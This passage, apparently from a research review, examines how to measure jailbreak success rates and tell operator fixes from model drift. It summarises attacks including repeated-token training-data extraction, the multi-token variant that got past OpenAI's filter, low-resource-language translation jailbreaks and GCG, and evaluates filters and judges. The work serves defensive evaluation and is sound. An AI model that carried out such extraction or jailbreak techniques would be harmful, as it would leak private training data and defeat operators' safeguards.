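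In an invented example, the reported attack succeeds in 60 of 100 tries in May and 20 of 100 in July. Over the same period, the comparison attacks fall from 50 successes in 100 to 40. The difference in differences is

(20 − 60) − (40 − 50) = −30 percentage points

The reported attack lost 40 points, but the comparison attacks lost 10 without any report, so the method attributes only the other 30 to something specific to the reported attack. Each of the four rates contains sampling error, and the standard error combines them:

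SE = √[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 100] ≈ 0.094

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 18 points and a 95% interval of about −48 to −12. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the specific effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. With 25 tries per group instead of 100, the margin would double to about 37 points and the interval would include zero. The correct interval would also be wider if the 100 tries were ten prompts sent ten times each.

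The method assumes that without a fix, both sets of attacks would have changed by the same number of points. This assumption can fail in several ways.

An update can affect some types of attack more than others, so the comparison attacks should be of the same type as the reported one. The GPT-3.5 update of February 2024, for example, stopped most hand-written jailbreaks but not PAIR. A tester who compared a hand-written prompt with PAIR would have found a large "fix" that was probably just a result of the model change.

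If the comparison attacks are too similar to the reported one, however, the fix may stop them as well. Suppose a thorough repair reduces the success rate of the reported attack from 60% to 20% and that of closely related attacks from 50% to 10%. Both have fallen by 40 points, so the difference in differences is zero and the comparison misses the repair. Adding a second comparison set of unrelated attacks would help to reveal it. If the related attacks fall along with the reported one and the unrelated attacks don't, the most likely explanation is a repair of the shared weakness.

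The starting success rates matter too, because an attack that succeeds 5% of the time can't fall by more than five points. If a general update halved every success rate, the reported attack would drop from 60% to 30% and a comparison attack that started at 5% would drop to 2.5%. Subtracting the second change from the first would then give a specific effect of −27.5 points where none exists.

Finally, if researchers reported attacks because they did well but picked the comparison attacks without regard to success, only the reported attacks would be expected to do worse on a second test, even without a fix. Measuring both sets twice before reporting anything to the operator would reveal this problem and show whether their success rates were already diverging.

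### The training-data extraction case

The best-documented fix to a live language model concerns privacy rather than harmful requests. In July 2023, researchers working on an unrelated paper noticed that highly repetitive prompts made ChatGPT abandon its usual chat style and produce unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including personal contact details.

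The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August and published it on 28 November, after the customary 90-day disclosure period, according to their summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. 404 Media then reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* that ChatGPT was flagging the published request as a violation of its terms.

In *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), Breitenbach and Wood, two security engineers at Dropbox, report that by January 2024 OpenAI's API rejected prompts that repeated a single token too often. A tester who replayed the original attack would have seen it fail and could have correctly concluded that OpenAI had made a fix. But when the engineers repeated sequences of more than one token, they again got training data, this time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported this to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability, and on 29 January the engineers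 found that the filter also blocked the longer sequences.

The original researchers had tried words of more than one token and reported that these "never" worked. That is compatible with the Dropbox result, because the 2023 test asked the model to repeat the words, while the Dropbox engineers put the repetition in the prompt. When the engineers asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-word phrase, it did so for more than 10,000 tokens. Breitenbach and Wood believe that OpenAI's first filter followed the published paper's focus on single tokens. If so, the filter left a gap because it relied on a finding about only one way of delivering the attack. Someone testing a fix should therefore vary both the wording of an attack and how it reaches the model.

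Even in this case, the date of the first fix is uncertain. Breitenbach and Wood write in one passage that OpenAI introduced the filter after the paper came out, and in another that OpenAI had begun filtering by the time it was published. The second fix can be dated to within five days because they had a working prompt and kept testing it.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023) had warned that a filter would not be enough. It distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is one way to take advantage of it. Here the exploit was the repetition, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorised training data and could be pushed into releasing it. A filter for repetition can stop the exploit without removing any of the memorised text.

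The 2023 paper shows how hard it can be to detect such text. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it and asked it to continue. It produced the exact next 50 tokens in only 3.5% of cases, while a related model with less chat training did so in 75%. An auditor who used only this ordinary test on the chat model would have missed nearly all of the memorised text, even though the researchers had already extracted it from the same model.

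A different attack confirmed that blocking the repetition was not a complete solution. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. More than 23% of attempts with their strongest version produced training text. They consider this attack harder to patch because a fix would require significant changes to the service. The results apply to models OpenAI offered in late 2023 and early 2024, and don't show whether current models have the same weakness.

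### How far a fix reaches

OpenAI's first filter apparently covered the examples in the paper and little more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defender can block a type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. They used six attack strategies and three target models, including GPT-4o, each protected by an input filter. For each strategy, a language model turned the observed examples into about 1,000 similar ones aimed at other harmful requests, which the defenders used to update their defences.

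The strongest of the five defences retrained the filter on these generated examples. Using one observed example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6% relative to the rate before retraining. The relative cut was 93.6% for variants that the defenders had not seen.

Another defence used regular expressions, rules that match patterns in text. After one example, it also reduced the success of familiar attacks at least fifteenfold, but it did noticeably worse on the variants. A tester who replayed only known attacks could have mistaken this defence for a broad repair.

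Peng and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests. The retrained filter refused only slightly more of them than before, so it did not work by blocking almost everything. But these requests were ordinary user questions, and the training had included questions from the same collection, so the test doesn't show how the filter would treat a harmless request inside a jailbreak's wrapper. The jailbreak variants also came from a list chosen in advance, and an attacker who kept adjusting prompts against the updated filter might do better.

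More recent studies also find that filters often miss types of attack they haven't seen, and that updating them helps. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, a widely used filter, blocked as few as 12% of attacks of an unfamiliar type. The paper's own filter reached 100% after a median of two updates, while Llama Guard needed about twice as many. These figures measure how quickly a filter learns to block a type of attack it has now seen, so they don't show that it would block the next new type.

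Piet and colleagues measured how a jailbreak filter's accuracy changed over time, using jailbreaks and ordinary requests from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. Retraining it every week kept the average miss rate at 0.3%, with one in 1,000 harmless requests blocked by mistake. After the first month, the retraining needed no human labels because it used the filter's own earlier classifications. The method works when new jailbreaks resemble old ones, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the filter.

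Automatic retraining makes it harder to tell a fix from drift. A filter that retrains every week could start to block a jailbreak that nobody has reported and no employee has read. The change isn't quite drift, because the operator built the filter to stop new attacks, but nobody made it in response to a report either.

Rapid filter updates also make it harder to tell when a change happened. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's system adapts its filter to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. Over two months, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. This is partly the company's own account, and it concerns a small filter rather than a service like ChatGPT. If larger operators work at a similar speed, their filters could change several times between a tester's weekly replays of an attack.

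Operators can also change the model itself. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training a model to give a jailbroken request the same refusal it would give the plain one. The training used 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions, and the test used 100 different requests in the same format. Such a test can show that the training carries over to new requests, but not that it carries over to new kinds of jailbreak wrapper.

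A fix can stop an attack it was not built for. The patch in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) is a small learned prefix trained on a general collection of harmful requests. In tests on Google's open-weight Gemma model, three kinds of jailbreak worked every time without the patch, and the paper reports perfect safety with it. A model that refused everything would get the same score, so the result means little without a test on harmless requests. If the patch is as selective as its developers intend, an outsider would see several unrelated attacks fail on the same day and could easily attribute this to a new model.

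### How operators confirm a fix

Outside tests can't establish why an operator changed something, so the operator's confirmation is valuable. The Dropbox case is unusually complete because OpenAI acknowledged that the reported behaviour was a vulnerability, the filter changed within days, and the engineers who had reported it checked the result. OpenAI had asked them to wait 90 days before publishing but allowed them to publish after 55.

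The same report shows why a change soon after a complaint does not confirm the reported bug. Breitenbach and Wood had told OpenAI that some repetitive requests kept its servers busy for more than ten minutes, which an attacker might exploit to overload them. OpenAI introduced a time limit for such requests but did not confirm that the slow requests were a bug.

Jailbreaks fit poorly into the usual channels for confirming fixes. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws and often invite them to retest before closing a report. When OpenAI launched its programme in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Researchers could still send jailbreaks to OpenAI, but not as bounty claims that the company would have to accept or reject.

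Fixes to installed software usually leave a public record. A CVE entry gives a flaw a standard number and typically lists the affected versions, so that users know what to update. Flaws in hosted services traditionally got no entry, because customers had nothing to install. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to do anything. A similar record for a jailbreak could show when the operator changed the service, which layer it changed, and whether the change covers one prompt or a whole technique. Operators have some reason to withhold the last two details, since an attacker who learns that only the wrapper is blocked knows to rewrite it.

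## What does a failed replication say about a published attack?

A published jailbreak may fail for a later reader because the original claim was false. It can also fail when the claim was true, either by chance or because the reader's service, settings or judge differ from the original ones. The more likely such a difference is, the less the failure counts against the paper.

Let c be the probability that something important differs between the two tests, f the probability that a genuine attack fails when it does, and e the probability that it fails by chance when nothing differs. Then

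P(failure | claim true) = (1 − c) × e + c × f

Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a claim before testing it, a false claim would always fail the test, e is 5% and f is 90%. If the reader tests the original snapshot with the original settings and judge, c is 0, and a failure should lower that confidence to 17%. If c is 80%, which is plausible for a chat product a year later, a failure should lower it only to about 75%.

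### Four readings of a failure

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The claim was wrong | The attack fails on the original snapshot with the original settings, or independent judges find nothing harmful in the saved replies |
| The claim was true, and the operator has fixed the weakness | The saved prompts still work on the old snapshot but fail on the current service, which otherwise behaves much as before |
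| The claim was true, but successes were rare | Many replays produce an occasional success, or the original team kept the best of many tries |
| The paper never specified the claim well enough to test | Two reasonable ways of filling in the missing details give very different results |

An attack can stop working because the service has drifted, so the claim that the operator fixed the weakness needs separate evidence. Readers may still assume a fix because it would mean that the researchers were right and the operator did its job. If the old snapshot is gone and nobody saved the replies, a reader may be unable to tell whether the weakness was fixed or the original claim was never true.

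More than one explanation for a failed replication can be true at once. For example, a paper might report an 80% success rate for an attack that exploits a real weakness but works only 2% of the time. If the paper also doesn't say which model it attacked, a reader may never discover the error.

### A jailbreak in Scots Gaelic

In 2023, translating a harmful request into a language with little training data seemed to be enough to jailbreak GPT-4. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful instructions. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its replies back into English, and counted a success whenever the model engaged with the request on-topic. The attack succeeded for 43% of requests in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu, compared with under 1% in English.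 For 79% of the requests, at least one of four low-resource languages worked.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to repeat one of the published successes, a request in Scots Gaelic for instructions on making explosives. They used the same snapshot (gpt-4-0613), temperature of 0 and translation service. Because replies can vary even at temperature 0, they published three. All three began much like the original reply, which the 2023 paper had cut short after a few lines, but none contained any useful information about explosives when read in full. An older GPT-4 snapshot gave similar results.

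The replication got a different result from the original because the two used different definitions of success. Under the original counting rule, all three replies would probably have passed, since they engaged with the request. A fix can't explain the difference, because the model still complied, and neither can rarity, because all three replies went the same way. The replication therefore supports the narrow claim that translation got past GPT-4's refusals, but casts doubt on the broader claim in the 2023 paper's abstract that GPT-4 gave actionable help 79% of the time. If the paper had printed the whole reply, readers could have seen the problem without rerunning the attack.

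One request can't show how many of the other successes were equally empty. Yong and colleagues had themselves noticed that the translated replies were less detailed than those from a popular English jailbreak.

To measure usefulness as well as compliance, Souly and colleagues built a new judge. A language model decides whether a reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1:

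score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If a compliant reply is rated 2 for specificity and 3 for being convincing, the new judge converts those ratings to 0.25 and 0.5 and averages them, giving a score of 0.375. A simpler judge that only searches for refusal phrases would give the same reply the maximum score of 1. On 1,361 replies that people had also rated, the phrase-matching judge overestimated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new judge overestimated it by 0.01.

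With this judge, 37 jailbreaks against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B usually scored well below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them. One reason seems to be that jailbreaks make models worse at answering. Souly and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so it was unlikely to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to get the least useful answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

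These lower scores are weaker evidence against the original papers than the Gaelic test. An average score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% success rate, and many of the original papers had attacked other models. GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request, still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the other two models, so Souly and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models to resist it. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from improved defences.

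Later work on translation attacks shows how easily a reader could mistake another cause for a fix. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that simply translating a harmful request no longer works well on newer models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Spreading the request over several turns still works, but less often in Zulu and Xhosa than in English. The paper attributes this gap to poor machine translation rather than better safety training in those two languages, because human translators raised the success rates by 28.6% for Xhosa and 30.6% for Zulu.

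Poor translation is a good explanation for the gap between languages, but a doubtful one for the decline since 2023, because Yong and colleagues also used machine translation and their attack succeeded most often in Zulu. The newer study tested different models, so its results can't show whether OpenAI ever fixed the weakness in GPT-4.

### How often papers identify their target

Souly and colleagues could rule out an update because the 2023 paper named its snapshot, but most papers from that period did not. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers that used language models in security research, from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half studied the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding bugs.

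Two reviewers from a team of 15 independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their differences. Only 25 of the 648 ratings had to go to a larger group. Agreement between reviewers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.55, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so some individual ratings are debatable.

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases the reviewers found. The counts below include papers that were partly or probably affected.

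| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear model identity | 62 | 0 |
| Test data leaked into training data | 47 | 10 |
| Findings extended to untested models | 34 | 5 |
| Inputs too long for the model | 24 | 10 |
| One fixed or inadequate prompt | 23 | 5 |
| Reliance on irrelevant features of the data | 22 | 2 |
| Unchecked training data from the internet | 20 | 0 |
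| Unchecked labels from a language model | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text written by models | At least 10 | 0 |

Unclear model identity was the most common pitfall. It fully affected 53 papers (73.6%) and partly affected another nine (12.5%), and none of them mentioned it. These papers lacked details such as the model snapshot or, for open-weight models, the exact version of the files. A reader who fails to reproduce one of these results can't be sure they tested the same model.

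If a paper identifies its model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo", a replicator who picks the wrong snapshot could get a success rate more than three times too high or too low. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key in the system prompt, told them to keep it confidential, and tried to extract it with 16 kinds of attack, making about 1,000 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the January 2024 snapshot. This fits the recovery in attack success that Liu and colleagues found between the same two snapshots with other attacks.

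The differences for other models were much smaller. The two GPT-4 snapshots had rates of 9.6% and 8.1%, and the three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots ranged from 1.8% to 2.3%. With 1,000 attempts per snapshot, these differences could be due to chance, though Evertz and colleagues call such differences notable. GPT-4o's rate fell from 1.0% on its first snapshot to 0.1% on its second, or from about ten successes to one.

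Evertz and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attacks succeeded 32% of the time with 2-bit weights, 10% with 8-bit weights and 21% without quantization. They conclude that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. But one copy of Llama 2 7B showed the opposite, with 1.6% at 2 bits and 6.1% without quantization, so a replicator can't simply correct for the difference.

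Even the number of bits doesn't fully identify a model. Evertz and colleagues obtained CodeLlama 7B from two sources of ready-made copies, Ollama and TheBloke. Without quantization, the attacks succeeded at similar rates on the two copies, 18% and 19%. At 8 bits, the rates were 14% for Ollama's copy and 63% for TheBloke's. A paper that reported only "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" would omit the copy's source, even though the success rate differed more than fourfold between the two sources.

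The same problem affects research that uses models as tools. Evertz and colleagues re-implemented a method for detecting hate speech whose original paper identified the model only as GPT-4. The method caught 82% of hateful posts with gpt-4-0613 but 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview. A replicator who chose the second version could easily have concluded that the method didn't work.

Other pitfalls can inflate a published result from the start. In another of the case studies, adding a fifth of the test data to the training data raised bug detectors' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. A replication without this leak would get a lower score even if the model were the same, and the right conclusion would be that the original result was inflated.

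However, 27 of the 47 leakage cases in the review were only "likely", meaning that the test data had been public before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues checked seven models for one well-known dataset, and none of the models could reproduce any of the 100 commit messages or 100 functions tested. Some of the suspected leaks may therefore never have happened.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

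*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides the best evidence that published jailbreaks can be reproduced. It describes a system that uses AI agents to turn papers into working code. One agent extracts a plan from the paper, another writes the program, and a third checks the program against the plan line by line and sends back corrections. The system then tests the attack on the model named in the paper, with the same requests and, where practical, the same judge. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

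Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average is so close to zero because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring the direction, Fang and colleagues give an average gap of 5.7 points. Three of the differences in their results table don't match the rates beside them, and recalculating from the rates gives 5.9. On the recalculated figures, 18 attacks came within five points of the published rate and six missed it by more than ten:

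| Attack | Target | Published | Reproduced | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | GPT-4o | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Some of this spread is probably due to chance. Two measurements of a true 80% rate would differ by about six points on average with 50 independent attempts in each test, and by about two points with 520.

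The result suggests that these papers mostly reported their success rates honestly, but it provides little evidence about services that have changed. All 30 targets were hosted models, and Fang and colleagues could evidently still reach them under the names GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their results table doesn't list the snapshots used, and GPT-4o, the target for 19 of the attacks, had at least three. A close match might mean that both teams attacked the same snapshot, or that the attack worked equally well on two different ones.

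A match can also hide two changes that cancel out. Fang and colleagues attribute their largest overshoot, for SATA-MLM, partly to better handling of retries, which made the rebuilt attack stronger than the original. If the target had become harder to attack in the meantime, the same improvement could have brought the rate back up to the published figure.

The procedure also treated low results differently from high ones. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, another agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them, but an attack that overshot by the same amount got no such review. The review covered six attacks and reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the overall average difference from the published rates would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. That is still small, but repairing only the low results makes the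 agreement look better.

Fang and colleagues report in their conference slides that, besides checking success rates, they compared four of the rebuilt attacks with the originals on eight criteria, including the order of steps and the number of tries allowed. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16. Replicators can also publish their code and data so that others can check their work. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025), which covers research that relied on commercial models, comes with its data and reproduction framework. If a bug in the replicator's code made a replication fail, publishing the code gives the original team a chance to find it.

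The project shows most clearly that a replication can fail because the paper left out details. Of the 30 attacks, 22 came with usable code from the original researchers. For five of these, Fang and colleagues also built a version from the paper's text alone. The average success rate was 66.5% without the original code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For an attack called GTA, which had a published success rate of 100%, the rate was 48.6 percentage points lower without the code. A replicator working only from the GTA paper could have seen the attack fail about half the time and blamed OpenAI's updates, when the cause was missing details such as default settings and the exact format of the prompts.

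A replication can succeed even when details are missing. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable code, and replications of seven of those came within ten points of the published rate. Simple attacks that fit a single template stay about as effective when someone rebuilds them from a description, but attacks with many interacting parts can become much less effective.

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. TAP, which had succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o in the matched test, never succeeded on GPT-5.1. A reader who tried TAP only on GPT-5.1 would have seen it fail every time, even though the original claim about GPT-4o had replicated well.

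### Is one recorded success enough?

Some security researchers would say that replication is unnecessary, because one recorded success proves that a service has a weakness, even if later attempts fail. On this view, the operator should repair the weakness whether or not anyone can repeat the attack, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

This is largely correct for the claim that an attack worked at least once. The results from Souly and colleagues also support the argument's practical side. Most of their 37 jailbreaks did worse than advertised, but choosing the best one for each request gave average scores of at least 0.95 on all three models. Picking the highest of 37 noisy scores exaggerates the danger somewhat, but the weak results of most individual attacks plainly did not mean the models were safe.

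The published record still has to show a real success, though. GPT-4 really did give the Gaelic reply, and it looked like dangerous help until someone read a complete version. Repeating the attack was useful because the published record was incomplete. Otherwise, a second judge could have checked the claim without sending GPT-4 another request.

A single success is weak evidence of how often an attack works. If the attack succeeded on its only try, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is 5%. If it succeeded once in 100 tries, the bound is about 0.05%. If the paper doesn't report the number of tries, the rate could be almost anything above zero. An operator deciding which of 20 reported jailbreaks to fix first would want to know whether each works every time or once in 1,000 tries, but can't tell from one saved reply.

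Single successes also can't show that one method is better than another, since a method that works 90% of the time and one that works 1% of the time can both produce an impressive example. A failed replication can therefore overturn a ranking of methods even if every success in the original paper was real.

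## Can attacks tested at different times be compared?

Papers that introduce a new jailbreak usually claim that it beats earlier ones. If the researchers copy success rates from earlier papers, they are comparing attacks on different versions of a service, often with different judges and counting rules. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that any comparison of success rates has to meet. Most of their examples are comparisons within a single study, but both conditions are harder to meet when the tests are two years apart.

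### What a success rate estimates

The probability that an ASR estimates depends on what Chouldechova and colleagues call the threat model, which consists of a criterion for success, a population of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. For a single try, the probability is

α = P[s(R; P) = 1]

where P is a request drawn at random from the population, R is the reply that the attack gets, and s is 1 if R truly meets the criterion for success. A judge only approximates s. With several tries, α also depends on the counting rule.

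Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity, and running more attempts helps with neither. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two underlying success probabilities would answer the researchers' question. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own probability.

Their main example of an incoherent comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, while GCG succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation varies the model's sampling settings. For each request, it collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. GCG refined a string to add to the request over 500 steps, then collected one reply. The 89% therefore estimates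 roughly how often at least one of 392 replies is harmful, while the 31% estimates how often a single reply is. Even a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

In the temperature experiment mentioned earlier, Chouldechova and colleagues used two sizes of Llama 2 and collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each of 49 temperature settings. The average success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 replies rose with temperature.

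Higher temperatures had this effect because they spread the successes over more requests. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The average success rate for one try is 20%, and 20% of the requests succeed at least once in 49 tries. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the average for one try is still 20%, but almost all 100 requests will succeed at least once in 49 tries.

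Chouldechova and colleagues also gave plain harmful requests as many tries as a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues allowed about 50 tries for each jailbreak but only one for the plain request, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. With 50 tries at a temperature of 2.0, the plain requests reached 83%. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study, LAA, scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and false positives accumulate over 50 tries, so the 83% may be too high. Even so, researchers who count the best of many tries should show that their jailbreak beats repeating the plain request as many times.

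The choice of requests can also make a measurement invalid. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests that they took to violate OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy plainly allowed, so a model that answers those two hasn't failed. Operators may also revise their policies over time, so a set of "harmful" requests from 2024 could include some that the operator now wants its model to answer.

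### An old method against a new defence

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the target, which may have changed in response to the attack. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers often respond to a reported attack by adding filters or fine-tuning the model against it. This doesn't always happen quickly, as the studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed, but after two years developers may well have included a well-known method in safety training. The old method would then be tested against defences built partly to stop it, while a new method would not, so a lower ASR for the old method today doesn't show that it was the weaker idea.

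In an invented example, method A scores 70% on a 2024 snapshot, and method B scores 40% on a live service in 2026. When researchers re-run A on the 2026 service, it scores 15%. All three tests use the same requests, judge, counting rule and number of tries.

| | 2024 snapshot | 2026 service |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70% | 15% |
| Method B | Not tested | 40% |

A's 70% and B's 40% don't show which method is better, because the two methods were tested on different targets. A reader who saw only these two published figures might think that B was worse than A.

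A's success rate fell from 70% against the 2024 snapshot to 15% against the 2026 service, which supports the conclusion that the 2026 service resists A much better. The drop doesn't show that the service resists jailbreaks in general any better, since the operator may have trained it on A's published prompts.

Success rates of 15% for attack A and 40% for attack B support the claim that B works better on this service now. With 100 requests per attack, the 95% interval for the difference is about 13 to 37 percentage points, treating the two sets of results as independent. This comparison is all an operator needs to decide which attack to deal with this month.

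But B may still not be the better idea. Suppose general improvements to the model alone would have cut A's rate from 70% to 45%, and training on A's own prompts removed the other 30 points. Without that training, A would score 45% and beat B. Once operators have had two years to study B, it might score 15% as well.

Testing B on the 2024 snapshot would fill the empty cell in the table. If B scored 50%, A was the stronger method against that model and the order has since reversed. If B scored 90%, it would be ahead on both targets, which would be much better evidence that it is the stronger method. If the snapshot is older than both papers, its developer can't have trained it on either, although A's inventors may have tuned their method on that model. Nobody can run the test once the provider withdraws the snapshot.

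### Designs that allow a comparison

The most direct solution is to run every method on one service over the same period, switching methods after each request so that an update or stricter account checks affect them all about equally. Fang and colleagues' tests of 30 rebuilt attacks show that large comparisons using the same requests and judge are feasible. However, somebody has to rebuild the older methods, and a careless rebuild makes the new method look better by comparison. Researchers also have a reason to spend more time tuning their own method than the older ones.

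Studies from different years can be connected if each re-runs the same older method as an anchor. Suppose a 2024 study reports a success rate of 80% for method C and 70% for the anchor, and a 2026 study reports 40% for method B and 15% for the anchor. C beat the anchor by 10 points, and B beat it by 25. Medical researchers make similar indirect comparisons between two drugs when separate trials have tested each against the same third drug.

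The conclusion that B is better than C depends on the anchor being as good a basis for comparison in 2026 as it was in 2024. If operators have trained their models against the anchor since 2024, B's lead over it is inflated. Using several anchors of different types would reduce this risk. One could be the plain harmful request, given as many tries as the jailbreak, because it contains no jailbreak wording for an operator to block.

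With an open-weight model, a team in 2026 can attack the same weights that another team attacked in 2023, but the weights are only part of the target. *AdversariaLLM* corrected several faults in how existing software split text into tokens, and the success rate of GCG rose by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm. Some models also have chat templates that insert the current date, so identical prompts can produce different inputs on different days. The AdversariaLLM toolbox stores every token the model received so that researchers can detect such changes.

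Results on an old open-weight model also don't show how well a method would work against the filters and routers of a live service. Researchers may have practised on a popular old model for so long that their methods fit it unusually well.

If both teams saved the replies they received, a later researcher can apply one judge to all of them, which removes differences between judges without sending new requests. The choice of judge can reverse the result of a comparison. In an example Chouldechova and colleagues take from the paper that introduced LAA, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

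Even one judge can be unfair if it makes different mistakes on different models' replies. If it correctly flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of harmless ones, the expected success rate on a single try is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones for one system, and has rates of 90% and 30% for the other. If both error rates are known for each system, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

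α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies from each target. This is especially worthwhile when the targets are years apart, because newer models may write in ways that confuse an older judge. Claude 2.1, for instance, gave safe replies in a distinctive way that two judges often marked as harmful.

Finally, each method should get the same budget, but researchers can count a budget in several ways. The AdversariaLLM toolbox records queries, elapsed time and computing operations, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling replies to it. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Generation Exploitation got 392 final replies per request and GCG got one. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that GCG typically makes 512 queries at each of its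 500 steps. That is 256,000 queries for one prompt, so by query count GCG had by far the larger budget. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps succeeded.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has put several of these designs into practice. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe sending 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open-weight models. Each model received every request both plainly and inside jailbreaks, with the same settings and the same judge. The main measure is the Resilience Gap,

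RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

where NVR is the share of replies that don't violate MLCommons' safety standard. Across all eight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

Comparing the attacks with the plain requests separates a jailbreak's effect from a model's general willingness to answer. For violent crime, the models gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of requests without a jailbreak and 16.67% with one, so the jailbreaks account for nearly all of the unsafe replies under attack. For sexual content, the rate was 20.31% without a jailbreak and 17.67% with one, so on average the jailbreaks slightly reduced unsafe replies.

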